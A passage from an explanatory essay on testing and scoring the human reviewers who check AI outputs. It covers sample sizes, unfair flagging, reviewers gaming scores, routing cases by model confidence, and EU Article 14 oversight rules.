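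Test cases needed ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

If a reviewer catches half of all errors, the office needs about 96 wrong outputs to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points, and about 384 to estimate it to within 5. It also needs a similar number of right outputs, so scoring one person to within 10 points takes about 200 tests.

At five minutes each, 200 tests would take each reviewer almost 17 hours, or more than 800 hours for a staff of 50. A reviewer who handles 40 outputs a day, one in 20 of them a test, would need 100 working days, or about five months, to finish. By then the supplier may have updated the AI, and her old rates may no longer apply. Checking ordinary work instead would be even slower. If 10% of outputs were wrong, an expert would have to establish the truth in about 1,000 cases to find 100 errors.

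Measuring the over-reliance and under-reliance rates defined at the start takes even more tests, because they count only cases where the advice contradicts the person's first answer. Someone who is right 80% of the time without advice would need about 500 tests with right advice to produce 100 in which her first answer was wrong, and another 125 with wrong advice to produce 100 in which her first answer was right.

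Finding reviewers at the extremes takes far fewer tests. The sceptic in the example would miss five wrong outputs in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts, so the office can be fairly sure that a reviewer who does so isn't like her. Telling a reviewer who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 70% would take about 290 wrong outputs per reviewer. Test cases can therefore identify people who approve or reject almost everything, but are much less useful for ranking the rest.

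If an office repeats small tests often, it will also flag people unfairly. Suppose 100 reviewers all catch 60% of errors, and each month the office gives each of them 20 wrong outputs and flags anyone who catches fewer than eight. It will flag about two people by chance each month. Over a year, it will flag about 22 of the 100 at least once, although all are equally good.

### What scoring does to reviewers

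Reviewers who know how their employer scores them can aim for the score. A reviewer scored only on missed errors can get a perfect result by rejecting everything, and one scored only on discarded outputs can get it by approving everything.

A single overall error rate doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on how many of the test outputs are wrong. In the example, the approver is wrong about 10% of real outputs and the sceptic about 38%. On a test in which half the outputs are wrong, his error rate would rise to 50% and hers would fall to 30%. An office using that test would rank the sceptic as the better reviewer, though she makes almost four times as many mistakes in real work. It should measure how often each reviewer approves wrong outputs and how often each rejects correct ones, then weight the two rates by how often the AI is wrong in practice and how much harm each kind of mistake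 does.

Pressure to perform can also change how much advice people accept without improving their choices. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then soon returned to normal. Pretrial misconduct barely changed. Individual feedback might work better, since an election is a cruder kind of scrutiny than a private report on someone's errors, but the study suggests that people who feel watched may choose the decision that is easiest to defend.

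Constant testing is also a form of surveillance. A reviewer's record could affect her pay or lead to her dismissal, and she might reasonably object if chance alone can get her flagged. Staff may share the answers to test cases or learn to recognise the cases, especially if planted mistakes are more blatant than real ones. An employer could reduce these problems by showing each person her own results first, acting only on large differences that persist, and using the results to assign training rather than to punish. These limits make it less rewarding to game the tests, but they also give a reviewer who approves everything less reason to change.

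### Giving cases to the people who judge them best

If some reviewers are better than others, an organisation can send the better ones the cases where review matters most. Suppose the AI in the example can flag 200 outputs as uncertain, and these include 70 of the 100 errors. The office gives these to the sceptic and accepts the other 800 without review. She catches 56 of the 70 errors and discards 52 of the 130 good outputs. The original arrangement caught only 40 errors, discarded 180 good outputs and needed five times as many reviews.

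Dividing questions between an AI and people by confidence works well only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues tried this with a small OpenAI model and people recruited online, using the confidence of both. The model was right on 68.9% of questions. The people were right and the model wrong on another 8.9%, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have reached 77.8%. The best method they tried reached only 69.3%, because the model was often about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

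Reviewers' skill also varies by task, so the office would have to measure it separately for each. In the same study, the model beat a majority vote of the people in seven of the eight types of task used to test routing. In the eighth, spotting hidden agendas, the people won by one question out of 60. Specialists might well have done better than these participants, but an employer can't assume that its reviewers can improve on an AI just because they are human.

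Picking the best reviewers also causes problems. If a court let only its best 10% of judges override the algorithm, those judges couldn't hear every case, and defendants who came before other judges would have no chance of an override. Some of the chosen judges would have done well by luck and would do worse in future. Reviewers who rarely see difficult cases may lose their skill.

In the European Union, Article 14 requires that people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to override it "in any particular situation", as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. If an employer found that a reviewer's overrides were worse than chance, it probably couldn't leave her in charge and take away that power, but it could assign the oversight to someone else. The article doesn't stop employers from measuring how often their reviewers discard good outputs, and the unfinished standards could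 recommend this.
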